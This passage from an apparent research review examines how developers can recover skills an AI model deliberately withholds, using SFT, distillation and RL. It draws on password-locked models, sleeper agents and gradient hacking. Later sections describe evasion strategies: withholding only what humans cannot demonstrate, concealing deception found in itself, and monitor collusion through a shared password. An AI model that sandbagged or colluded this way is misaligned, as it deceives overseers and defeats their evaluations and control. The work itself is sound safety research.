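Reverse KL is steadier when it is computed over the whole distribution instead of only the sampled tokens. With sampled tokens, about six-sevenths of the average update comes from the one attempt in a million where the student uses the skill. In every other attempt, the teacher's score can only lower the probability of the bad option, which has little effect on a student that is nearly certain of it. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the same weakness in ordinary students, whose most confident tokens receive very small updates even when the teacher disagrees.

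These figures describe how fast a model learns. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* notes that a token that gets almost no direct push may still be learnable, because training in other situations can also change its probability. A developer with a limited budget still shouldn't count on that.

To save computation, developers often compare only a few tokens at each step, and the choice of tokens can exclude the withheld one. According to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), one common version keeps the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. This version therefore leaves out a withheld token that the student gives a one-in-a-million probability.

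Fu and colleagues instead compare the student and teacher on the teacher's most likely tokens, which raised their student's mathematics average to 41.7%. But they use reverse KL and rescale the student's probabilities for these tokens to add up to 1. If the student puts nearly all its probability on a bad token outside the teacher's list, the rescaled loss doesn't reflect this, and training only adjusts the proportions among the listed tokens. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) avoids the problem by using forward KL on the teacher's most likely tokens without rescaling the student's probabilities, which moves probability onto the list from outside it. This looks like the most suitable version for a withholding model.

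Forward KL still trains the student only in situations it reaches. If using a skill takes two unlikely decisions in a row, training has to make the first reasonably common before the student practises the second. A complete demonstration trains both at once. Thinking Machines Lab likewise notes that SFT can add new tokens to those the student produces, while reverse KL works with the tokens it already produces.

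The practical order is therefore SFT, then distillation. In the two-option example, once the skill appears in one attempt in a hundred, reverse KL needs only about 20 steps to raise that to one in two, so the choice between forward and reverse KL matters much less. If the developer skips SFT, forward KL is the safer choice.

### Demonstrations of the wrong tasks

A developer may have good demonstrations of some tasks but none of the tasks that matter most. To test how far unlocking generalises across domains, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and measured performance on the others. They divided the mathematics problems by topic and separately by difficulty, and the MMLU questions by subject. They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, and fine-tuned it on only one of the two.

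Unlocking usually generalised very well beyond the domain of the demonstrations. On mathematics, demonstrations from one domain worked as well as demonstrations from all of them. Demonstrations of programming also unlocked mathematics, and demonstrations of mathematics unlocked programming. On MMLU, performance in other subjects often recovered fully, but it depended on which subject the demonstrations came from.

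To test whether unlocking spread between domains because a single password locked them all, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained models with a different password for each domain. Unlocking still spread about as well, even with few demonstrations. They suggest that giving correct answers in general remains a more prominent option for the model than giving correct answers only in biology.

This is encouraging, but the separate locks were weaker. Compared with the single-password models, these models performed better without the password and worse with it, particularly when the domains were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty. If a model had barely learned to separate its domains, they would naturally unlock together.

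In another variation, Greenblatt and colleagues left one domain out of the locking and took the demonstrations from it. They describe this approach as not very effective, because the model had started withholding in that domain as well. In their detailed results, the model needed about as many demonstrations to unlock as an ordinary locked model.

All these models withheld behaviour because of a password. A model with a reason to hide its knowledge of dangerous pathogens might have no reason to hide its algebra, so algebra demonstrations would have no withholding to correct.

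When domains share only part of what controls a skill's use, demonstrations in one can also leave the skill only partly recovered in another. Suppose the model's logit for using the skill is the sum of a general part and a domain-specific part, and training moves both equally. The probability of using the skill starts at one in a million in both biology and chemistry, and the developer demonstrates only biology. When the probability reaches 99% in biology, it is only about 1% in chemistry, because only the general part's half of the logit increase carries over. Training updates shrink as the probability in biology approaches 100%, so chemistry then improves very slowly.

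In this simplified model, a developer who tested one attempt per chemistry problem would see almost no recovery, even though the probability had risen ten-thousandfold. RL on chemistry problems could then raise it further.

The main sign of this mismatch is therefore that performance recovers unevenly across domains. Before training on all the demonstrations, the developer can check for this by leaving out each demonstrated domain in turn and testing whether training on the others restores performance in it. If demonstrations in four domains reliably restore performance in a fifth, it is more plausible that they would also restore it in a sixth that nobody has demonstrated, though less so if the sixth is the one domain the model would have a motive to protect.

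The best remedy is to spread the demonstrations across many domains. A few demonstrations are often enough for tasks with long answers, so taking 16 from each of 32 domains loses little compared with taking 512 from one. In each new domain where the model still withholds, the first demonstration also has nearly its full training effect.

### Demonstrations in the wrong context

A model could also learn to do the demonstrated tasks properly when the input resembles its training data, and keep withholding elsewhere. The model can't avoid training on an example during SFT, but SFT doesn't determine which features of the example the model learns to associate with using the skill. If every demonstration begins with the same system prompt, the model could learn to use the skill only when that prompt is present.

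Earlier work on backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, gives reason to take this seriously. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used SFT to train models to misbehave when a trigger was present. According to Jang and colleagues, Hubinger's team then tried to suppress the behaviour with RL that did not include the trigger, and largely failed.

Later password-locked models had a similar structure to sleeper agents but were much easier to change, even though the training never included the password. The difference is probably that password-locked models withhold whenever the password is absent, so ordinary demonstrations train them on the inputs where they withhold, whereas there is almost nothing to correct in a sleeper agent's behaviour without its trigger.

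Jang and colleagues' context-dependent models were closer to sleeper agents, since they withheld their skills only when a trigger appeared. RL did not recover the most resistant of them even when training included prompts with the trigger, but SFT on demonstrations, half of which contained the trigger, quickly restored the biology model's skill.

The SFT test assumes that the developer knows the trigger. With a real model, the developer would probably have to include it by luck, though it wouldn't need to be in half the examples. In a set of 2,560 demonstrations, the numbers would be roughly:

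| Share of contexts that contain the trigger | Expected demonstrations with it | Chance that none has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,280 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 26 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.26 | 77% |

Imitation works in so few steps that a couple of dozen examples with the trigger might be enough, although a real model could memorise them as exceptions. Randomly varied contexts will probably miss a trigger that appears in one context in 10,000. It makes more sense to use prompts from real evaluations and real use, especially those where the model did unexpectedly badly, paired with good answers.

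If the developer finds a context where the model cooperates, on-policy distillation is another remedy. The student attempts the task in the suspect context, and a copy of the same model, prompted with the cooperative context, acts as the teacher. Both use the same tokenizer, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a teacher close to the student is easier to match. Forward KL would again be the better choice, and the method works only to the extent that the teacher actually cooperates.

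The developer should keep some contexts out of training to detect the mismatch. Suppose the demonstrations use eight system prompts, and the developer tests the model on those eight and two others. If it scores 90% with the familiar prompts and 40% with the new ones, it has learned to use the skill mainly where it has seen demonstrations. The developer can then add the two prompts to the training set and test on fresh ones. The model is probably generalising if the gap closes after a round or two. If each new prompt shows the same gap, the model is learning its contexts one at a time, and adding more prompts will never cover them all.

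Such a gap can appear only if the new contexts lack whatever the model is responding to. All ten prompts may share a feature that marks them as artificial, such as tidy file names or a task with no history. The model could then do well on every prompt and still withhold the behaviour in real use. The developer can check by comparing the model's scores on the prompts with the quality of its work on similar tasks in deployment records.

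## When the demonstrator is weaker than the model

The model may be better than any available demonstrator at some of the skills a developer most wants to see. The developer can still get demonstrations from a weak demonstrator, meaning a source whose work is worse than the model's best, such as a competent human or a small trusted model. Training on these demonstrations disrupts the withholding, because even a mediocre solution is better than what the model currently shows, but it also teaches the model to work at the demonstrator's level and repeat its mistakes.

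### How the two effects trade off

We can show this by adding a third option to the earlier two-option example. Suppose the model almost always gives a bad answer. One time in a million it gives a mediocre answer like the demonstrator's, and just as rarely it gives the excellent answer it is withholding. As before, each step of imitation raises the demonstrated answer's logit by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other answer's logit by that answer's probability.

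The excellent answer is so rare that its logit hardly moves, while the logit of the bad answer falls by almost 1 per step. The excellent answer therefore gains on the bad one, even though no demonstration contains it. Once the mediocre answer dominates, further training raises it at the expense of everything else. If $q$ is the probability of the mediocre answer, the probability of the excellent one is approximately

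$$0.001\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

| Imitation steps (roughly) | Mediocre answer | Excellent answer | Excellent answers expected in 80,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 40 |
| 12 | 90% | 1 in 3,300 | 24 |
| 60 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 |

The average quality of the answers rises throughout training, but the chance of an excellent one peaks after about seven steps. A developer who trained until the average stopped improving would leave very few excellent answers for RL to find and reinforce.

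The size of the peak depends on how much the demonstrations differ from the model's usual output. If the mediocre answer had started at one in a hundred, the excellent one would never have risen above five in a million.

This example treats the answers as unrelated. In a real model, a single decision to underperform might produce all the bad answers, and training against that decision could bring out excellent work directly. The model might instead switch to acting like a mediocre programmer, if it can already do that.

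### What Llama 7B's answers recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on their password-locked models by replacing the good demonstrations with answers from Llama 7B, an older open model. Llama 7B performed better than the models the locked ones had learned to imitate, but worse than the locked models did when given their passwords.

After fine-tuning, the locked models scored higher than Llama 7B itself, but often far below their ceiling. Adding more examples did not close the gap. A handful of good demonstrations had been enough on most tasks, so the quality of the examples mattered much more than their number.

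According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the earlier model was weaker, the score may have understated what Claude 3 could do.

A weak demonstrator's best work can still be good enough, as it was for Jang and colleagues' coding organism.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

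Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked models outscored Llama 7B because of *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model trained on a weaker one's answers ends up better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the idea at OpenAI as a stand-in for humans supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones, and measured the *performance gap recovered*:

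$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}.$$

If the teacher scores 40%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 60%, the student has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 50%. On language tasks such as judging sentiment, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

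A student can outperform its teacher because the teacher's errors are often hard to copy. The student already represents the task well internally, and the correct answers fit that representation better than the mistakes do. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, but that students started to copy the errors with enough training. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once.

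These students were not withholding any skills, and withholding could make the result worse. A model that is withholding a skill can fully satisfy the training objective by imitating the demonstrator, including its errors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors are today.

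Their best remedy on language tasks also looks unsuitable for a withholding model. They added a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the teacher. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. If the student's confident predictions are deliberately bad answers, the term would reinforce the withholding.

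### Does filtering out wrong answers help?

A developer with a way to check answers can discard the demonstrator's mistakes. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, compared three ways of using a weak teacher's worked solutions. They trained on all of them, only those with correct final answers, or only those with wrong ones. The students were Qwen2.5 models that had not yet learned to reason at length, and the teachers were smaller models that had. Average scores on five benchmarks, four of them in mathematics, were as follows:

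| Student | Teacher | Student before training | Teacher's own score | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 30.9% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32B | 14B | 38.9% | 54.7% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Correct solutions gave the best average every time, but wrong ones gave most of the same benefit. As in Du and colleagues' experiment, the students were probably learning how to reason at length, whatever the final answer. A withholding model that already reasons well has much less to gain from learning this. It needs demonstrations that show competent work, and a wrong answer may look much like what it was already producing.

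Other studies differ on how much correctness matters. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) also found that wrong solutions gave most of the improvement that correct ones did, and *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong answers could beat correct human-written ones. But in *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), which used reading-comprehension questions, a model trained only on correct examples did best, followed by one trained on all the examples and then one trained only on wrong examples.

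Keeping only correct solutions can also do harm, because it biases the training set towards easy problems. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% and 53.3% on two mathematics competitions, while models trained on only the 421 correct ones scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The filtered set was smaller, which may explain some of the difference, but it had also lost most of the long attempts at hard problems.

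Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found the same problem with a filter that needs no answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question from the weak model and kept a question only if enough of the ten agreed. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate but lowered the average difficulty of the questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. As the filter became stricter, the trained model's performance rose and then fell.

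To solve this, they trained the strong model on the filtered questions, had it answer the discarded ones, and kept the answers it gave consistently. For Llama 3 70B supervised by the 8B version, filtering alone raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 18.2% to 34.0%, and the extra stage raised it to 35.2%.

That extra stage is risky with a suspect model, because a model that deliberately gives the same wrong answer ten times would pass a consistency check. It is safer to sample more attempts from the weak demonstrator on the hard problems and check them with tests or an answer key.

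### Reinforcement learning after mediocre demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tested RL on its own before combining it with mediocre demonstrations. In one version, expert iteration, the locked model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and the team fine-tuned it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critiques. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so poor at mathematics that the locked model produced few good solutions to reinforce.

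The team then fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, a somewhat better model, before RL. This often led to high scores in fewer steps than RL alone. In the paper's appendix, the team calls the extra stage "very helpful" but advises ending it earlier than validation scores would suggest. One possible reason, shown by the three-option example, is that the average score can keep improving after the best answers start to become rarer.

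In later notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calls the results of the same experiments inconclusive, though they do seem to show some improvement from a small amount of training on mediocre demonstrations. The appendix's wording is therefore probably too strong.

The team also looked for *overshoot*, in which the model's score briefly rises above the level it would settle at after long training on mediocre examples. This might happen if a few such examples broke the model's general tendency to underperform. The team saw overshoot only on mathematics with Llama 7B's answers, and Redwood Research describes the effect as "small and inconsistent".

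The team also trained some models with an additional password that made them imitate the mediocre demonstrator, which comes closer to the case of a model that can already play a mediocre expert. When fine-tuned on the demonstrator's answers without any password, these models matched the demonstrator's level faster and overshot it by slightly less. This is weak evidence that a model able to imitate an average human convincingly would be harder to push past that level by imitation alone.

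Recent work on ordinary models supports the advice to stop SFT early. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and found that the one with the best score after SFT was often not the best after RL. Eight passes over the same data gave a higher score after SFT than two passes did, but a visibly lower score after RL. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a model given 10 steps of SFT on general data learned from RL almost as well as one given none, but models given more than 20 steps learned much less.

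Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the final result: the loss on held-out demonstrations and the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts. The second is especially useful here. In the three-option example, 64 attempts at each of 100 problems would produce about three excellent answers at the peak but most likely none after 5,000 steps.

RL can make up for the accuracy lost to a demonstrator's errors. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) corrupted the worked solutions used to train a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on school mathematics problems. When every solution was corrupted, average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. GRPO then raised it to about 60%, whatever the share of corrupted examples.

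Training on eight three-line additions with wrong answers and then running GRPO gave 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for GRPO alone. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly taught the model how to lay out an answer and that the reasoning came from RL. The model was not withholding anything, and a model that already lays out its answers properly might gain nothing from such examples. But the result shows that bad demonstrations need not do lasting damage if the model is then trained with an accurate reward and still tries better answers.

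### Unlocking a model with bad answers

Even examples no better than the locked model's own output can sometimes weaken the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues call this *weak sample unlocking*. In one experiment, they locked DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, to imitate a much weaker model when the password was absent. They then fine-tuned it for 200 steps on two of the weaker model's answers, so that it memorised them. Its score on other mathematics problems rose above its locked level.

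The effect was unreliable:

- It did not appear in models locked on writing programs, or clearly in tiny models locked from the start of training.
- On MMLU, it was strong when the team had locked the model using another model's probabilities for each answer, and much weaker when they had used the correct letters.
- Training on 64 bad answers at once had less effect than training on a few.
- Memorising a handful of refusals did not make GPT-3.5 more willing to answer harmful questions than training on varied text did.

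Random damage to the weights is a poor explanation, because adding noise to these models did not raise their scores. Noise had partly restored Jang and colleagues' coding organism, so the two kinds of lock may break in different ways.

The team's partial explanation is that even a bad answer contains some good tokens. A weak model sometimes gets a step right by luck, and the strong behaviour behind the password predicts that step better than the locked behaviour does, so memorising the answer slightly reinforces the strong behaviour. When the team left these tokens out of training, the effect fell by about half. Better weak models also produced larger effects, as this explanation predicts.

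A rival explanation is that the model treats the memorised answers as exceptions. Before the extra training, it has learned to answer badly in general. Training it repeatedly on two bad answers lets it memorise those two as special cases, and it goes back to answering the rest correctly. This fits the weaker effect with 64 examples, since that many bad answers look more like a general pattern. But it does not explain why memorising two exceptions would make the model lose a habit it had learned from thousands of examples.

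Greenblatt and colleagues found that weak sample unlocking had a small effect compared with good demonstrations, and that it worked best with four times as many passes over the data as they used for good demonstrations. It could still serve as a test for withheld skill that needs little data. Two bad answers can't teach a model mathematics, so a large rise in its score would be good evidence that it already had the skill, though the absence of a rise would be very weak evidence that it didn't.

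### Choosing a method

The right choice depends mainly on the verifier, which is whatever the developer uses to judge answers, such as a set of tests, an answer key, a human or a trusted model.

| Method | What the verifier must do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the demonstrations | Judge each demonstration correctly | Losing the hard problems |
| Use fewer demonstrations | Score a small test set afterwards | Results that vary between runs |
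| Stop early | Score a small test set repeatedly during training | Stopping too late |
| Continue with RL | Judge every attempt, including work better than the demonstrator's | Rewarding answers that only look good |

For early stopping, the test set needs correct answers from a source other than the weak demonstrator. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true answers peaked recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, while stopping when agreement with the weak teacher's answers peaked recovered only about 5 more. The test set also can't be tiny, because with 100 problems and a score near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so small differences between saved versions of the model could easily be noise.

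RL is the method that depends most on the verifier. A human who can't write an excellent proof may still be able to check one, and then RL can take the model well beyond the demonstrations. But if the verifier can only measure how closely an answer resembles the demonstrator's, RL will stop at the demonstrator's level too. The same happens if mediocre answers already pass, because excellent answers then earn no extra reward.

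A finer score can fix this, but only if it measures real quality. Greenblatt and colleagues tried rewarding programs according to GPT-3.5's rating of how correct they looked. The locked model improved faster at first, but its performance eventually fell because the highest-rated programs were not always correct.

A developer with a reliable verifier can filter the weak demonstrator's work while keeping as many hard problems as possible, train the model briefly on what remains, and start RL while the model's answers still vary. Without one, it is safer to use only a few demonstrations and a short training run, and to treat the resulting score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

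## Tasks that no one can demonstrate

Even a weak demonstrator shows part of the skill a developer is looking for. For some tasks, no human or trusted model can show any of it. What the developer can do then depends on what else is missing:

- *Success can be checked but not demonstrated.* A developer hides a secret code on a server that its own experts can't break into. A model that reports the code must have broken in, but nobody can show it how.
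- *Success can be neither checked nor demonstrated.* A developer asks a model for ideas on controlling much more capable models. The experts can't come up with the best ideas themselves, and they can't reliably tell which of the model's ideas would work.
- *Humans can't write the model's reasoning.* A programmer can write a good program, but the model plans its programs in internal lists of numbers instead of words, and nobody can write an example of that planning.

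### What checking can achieve

According to the optimistic *checkable-tasks hypothesis*, existing training can nearly always get a model to do a task it is capable of, such as breaking into the server, if the developer can tell when it has succeeded. A weaker version covers only tasks that the developer can also perform. Most of the SFT experiments support the weaker version, but the stronger one would be much more useful because people can check far more tasks than they can perform.

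If the stronger version is true, a model that still can't break into the server after training probably lacks the skill. Developers could also get useful work from models they don't trust, and use each recovered skill to check more of that work. For example, a model that reliably finds security holes could help check another model's code. The few exceptions would do little harm in ordinary work, where the developer sees that a task has failed and moves on. In a test for dangerous skills, developers are reassured when the model fails, so an exception that nobody recognises could be disastrous.

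The main argument for the hypothesis is that the skill is already in the weights and the reward favours any change that brings it out. The main objection is that RL has nothing to reward until the model succeeds at least once.

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger (2023) sorts evaluations by what a developer must assume to trust them. If the developer only prompts the model, they must assume it isn't gaming the test. If they first train it on the task with RL, they must assume it isn't exploration hacking. If they fine-tune it on examples of the same kind as the test questions, the model does no exploring, so they only have to assume it isn't *gradient hacking*, which means thinking in ways that influence how training changes it. For example, a model might commit itself to failing badly whenever it notices that its goals have changed, so that training for good performance doesn't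 change its goals.

Hubinger expects gradient hacking to be very difficult and thinks developers can probably trust evaluations that use this kind of fine-tuning until models are well beyond human ability. Possible exceptions are models that can edit their own weights or record their commitments in a database.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports this view for current models with evidence from tamper resistance, the attempt to build models that fine-tuning can't easily change. Tamper-resistance researchers can adjust a model's weights directly, while a gradient hacker can act only through its own thoughts and outputs. Yet a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo one of the researchers' methods. If they can't find weights that resist fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability should struggle to reach such weights too. The argument would weaken if tamper resistance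 improved. SFT also recovered very little from Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model, although a longer run might have recovered more.

The evaluations Hubinger trusts most require examples of success. Developers turn to RL for tasks they can judge but not perform, and exploration hacking remains possible on those tasks. Hubinger's partial solution is to fine-tune on whatever weak examples exist and then continue with RL. This works only while the model has trouble telling which cases humans can demonstrate.

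### Rewards without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how far rewards alone could unlock their password-locked models. Besides expert iteration, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. In one version, the model wrote new answers in each of 12 rounds, about 26,000 in total. Like expert iteration, this version recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critiques.

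RL's success depended on how well the locked model did without its password, which is why RL did worse on mathematics. In an extreme case, the team locked models to produce random tokens, and RL generally couldn't find good answers to reinforce.

Recovering a skill could be harder when a model deliberately withholds it than when a model imitates Pythia-1B. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their weak models to copy the strong model's answers, and they acknowledge that this left RL some signal that more realistic cases might lack. A model that imitates a poor programmer still solves some problems. But if a model used a withheld skill only once in a million attempts, the 32,000 solutions in a full run of expert iteration would have about a 3% chance of including an example of it.

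Jang and colleagues confirmed that rewards can fail to recover withheld behaviour, since several of their model organisms resisted RL. Their results also suggest that the strategy for withholding can matter more than how reliably the model follows it. On the multiple-choice biology test, one organism's strategy was to give any wrong answer. It followed this strategy about 95% of the time, but RL still recovered much of its skill. Another organism's strategy was to pick the shortest answer. It did so only about 80% of the time, yet it resisted RL even when they sampled more attempts per question.

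One possible reason is that the shortest answer is sometimes correct, so RL sometimes rewarded the strategy itself. If so, the earlier estimates of how many slips RL needs are too low for strategies that earn some reward.

Random noise in a model's weights or internal activity might also produce a first success without any demonstration. Redwood Research suggests that noise could force more varied attempts, but reports that it hadn't helped in earlier work. Noise partly restored the skill in Jang and colleagues' coding organism, but too much noise destroyed it. Adding noise is worth trying because it requires few resources, but a failure would be weak evidence that the skill is absent.

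So far, the checkable-tasks hypothesis fits models that withhold carelessly but fails for some that researchers trained to withhold well. It is still unclear how rare such exceptions would be among models that nobody trained to withhold.

### How one demonstration could release other skills

A demonstration could also start Redwood Research's cascade, in which one slip by a pooled model leads to others. Training on one withheld behaviour might weaken the model's general tendency to withhold, so that it produces other withheld behaviours and RL reinforces the ones that work. If this kept repeating, it could eventually bring out skills that no human has.

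The argument assumes that training on one withheld behaviour carries over to others. The two-option example can show how much has to carry over. Raising a skill from one in a million to one in two increases its logit by about 13.8. Suppose a fraction $s$ of that increase also reaches the next withheld skill, which starts at one in a million too. Its probability becomes approximately

$$10^{-6(1-s)}.$$

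In a run of 80,000 attempts, the results would be:

| Share that carries over | Probability of the next skill | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| One tenth | 1 in 250,000 | 0.3 | 27% |
| One quarter | 1 in 32,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| One half | 1 in 1,000 | 80 | practically certain |

Suppose a cascade has to pass through ten skills, with a separate run for each, and a single appearance is enough for RL to recover a skill. With a carry-over of one quarter, the cascade would reach the tenth skill about 43% of the time. With a carry-over of one tenth, it would reach it about twice in a million attempts. These figures are optimistic, because a single appearance often won't be enough in practice. Still, a fairly small difference in generalisation could decide whether a cascade happens.

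The argument also assumes that the model can't withhold behaviour with near-perfect reliability. To stop the cascade, the model has to show some of the behaviours it used to avoid after each update, while never trying the rest. Redwood Research thinks this policy might be difficult to maintain. For the cascade to continue past human-level work, the grader also has to reward better work more highly.

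The password-locked models give some evidence against a rapid cascade, since RL took a moderate number of samples to unlock them and mediocre demonstrations produced little overshoot. But good demonstrations in one domain usually unlocked the others, which is the sort of generalisation a cascade depends on.

Jang and colleagues' context-dependent organisms give another reason for doubt. RL rewarded them for good work in ordinary contexts, and the most resistant ones kept withholding it in the others. However, a visible tag or line of code marked the boundary between those contexts, which is much easier to follow than a boundary between what humans can and can't demonstrate.

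The password-locked models probably didn't know they were underperforming, so Redwood Research proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would take a model that understands its situation and train it never to take a certain kind of action. They would then train it on a few trajectories containing that action and see what else it stops withholding.

### Giving up only what humans can show

A careful model might avoid a cascade by doing everything that humans could demonstrate and withholding the rest. For instance, a model that reviews code could report every flaw that a person might have planted and stay silent about the ones no person would find. Training it on planted flaws would have nothing to correct. Human demonstrations could make this worse by teaching the model to work like a competent human, which would be a convincing way to hide greater skill.

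In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report the kinds of security flaws that a weaker overseer would usually find and withhold the kinds that the overseer would usually miss.

The usual reply is that a model in real training has to guess where the boundary lies. It doesn't know how skilled the developer's experts are, what tools they have or what other models have already shown them. Suppose it withholds 100 behaviours, and each has an independent 5% chance of being one that the developer can demonstrate. The chance that the developer can demonstrate none of them is

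$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

To have a 95% chance of keeping all 100 hidden, the model would need to reduce the risk for each one to about 0.05%.

If the model wrongly judges that no human could have found a particular flaw, the developer trains it to report that flaw. Redwood Research suggests that this training might spread to flaws that human reviewers really cannot find. This reply depends on the same generalisation as the cascade. If each correction affects only the behaviour it targets, a model that withholds 100 behaviours will still withhold about 95 of them.

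The reply is also weaker against a model with only one secret. Under the same assumptions, such a model has a 95% chance of keeping it, and a single unknown security hole could do serious harm. The independence assumption also favours the developer, because human experts tend to overlook the same things. If the model understands what they overlook, its guesses could be right or wrong together.

In some cases the model may be able to infer what the developer has no examples of. Hubinger imagines a developer training a model to look for signs of deception inside models, including itself. The developer has examples of deception in other models. If the model is deceptive and finds its own kind of deception during an inspection, it can infer that the developer has no example of that kind, because otherwise the developer would already have caught it. The model can safely withhold this finding,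 and the developer may wrongly conclude that it isn't deceptive.

### Which domains look tractable

The prospects of eliciting a behaviour are good when experts can demonstrate it on roughly the tasks that matter, as they can in chess. They are also fairly good when the model hasn't yet learned the skill, as might happen with specialised safety research. A model that can't predict which of ten research methods will earn the most reward can't reliably avoid the best one. If it picked one method and never tried the others, it would still have a one in ten chance of picking the best. For a developer who wants useful work, a model that avoids learning a skill may therefore be less of a concern than one that already has the skill and withholds it.

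In an evaluation of dangerous skills, though, training that overcomes this kind of resistance could teach the model something it didn't know. The final score would then overstate what the model could do before training.

Recovering withheld behaviour is unlikely to work when the model can identify exactly which action to avoid and wouldn't take it by accident. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, and the two share a password that signals the monitor to ignore an attack. The developer can easily check whether an attack got past the monitor. But the attacker can avoid using the password during training, random sampling is very unlikely to produce it, and nobody else knows it. Training on demonstrations of ordinary attacks would help only if it also made the model stop withholding the password.

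Separate copies of a model might be able to follow the same complicated sabotage plan without communicating. If the model can recognise such a plan, it can also choose a worse one whenever developers test it.

### When nobody can check the answer

A model trained to produce safety ideas may not need exploration hacking to withhold good ones. If the grader can't tell which ideas would work, RL rewards those that look good. The model can then earn full reward with convincing ideas that fail, and more training may only make them more convincing.

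The developer can try to make part of the task checkable. People may understand a flaw in an argument once someone points it out, even if they could never have found it themselves, so the developer can reward a second model for finding flaws that people then confirm. This improves the grading, but the second model might also withhold the most important flaws. If the developer uses that model to check others, one unnoticed failure can make later checks unreliable too.

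Another option is to mix in research questions whose answers the developer knows but has never published. If the model can't distinguish these from open questions, withholding on the open ones means it risks also withholding on the answered ones, where the developer can catch it. The method gets weaker as the open questions go further beyond what the developer knows, because the model can then recognise them more easily.

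Hubinger notes that fine-tuning can test whether a model is able to do something, but not whether it would choose to do it by default. For example, training a model to reveal a plan for sabotage may show that it can make one, but doesn't show whether it would have carried one out.

### Reasoning that humans cannot write

Human experts already find it hard to write the long reasoning traces that current models produce. *Latent reasoning* would make this impossible, because the model would do its intermediate thinking in vectors that it never turns into words. Redwood Research uses the term "neuralese recurrence" for a version in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing body of work that moves reasoning into such vectors because doing so is more efficient.

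*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows. The measure is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable bottleneck, such as ordinary text. Text counts as a bottleneck if the model originally learned its tokens from human-readable data and developers haven't added outputs that lack human-readable meanings or made the model use the tokens as a code for something else.

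An ordinary language model has to write a token before it can continue, so the number of steps it can compute in sequence without writing anything is roughly proportional to its number of layers. A model with 100 layers, for example, can compute about 100 steps. If it could pass its internal state along for 10,000 tokens without writing anything, that could grow to about a million steps.

Sheffield and colleagues find that this depth has grown slowly in models with public weights. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the computation depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This suggests that text demonstrations still apply to much of what such models do. But by design, the measure excludes ordinary fine-tuning and RL, so a model can score low even if RL has made its written reasoning unreadable. Humans would still struggle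 to write demonstrations in the style of such reasoning.

It is unclear whether frontier models will move to latent reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) notes that turning thoughts into text discards a great deal of information, which gives developers a reason to switch. But models learn to reason in language during their initial training, and moving them away from it would probably take a lot of further optimisation.

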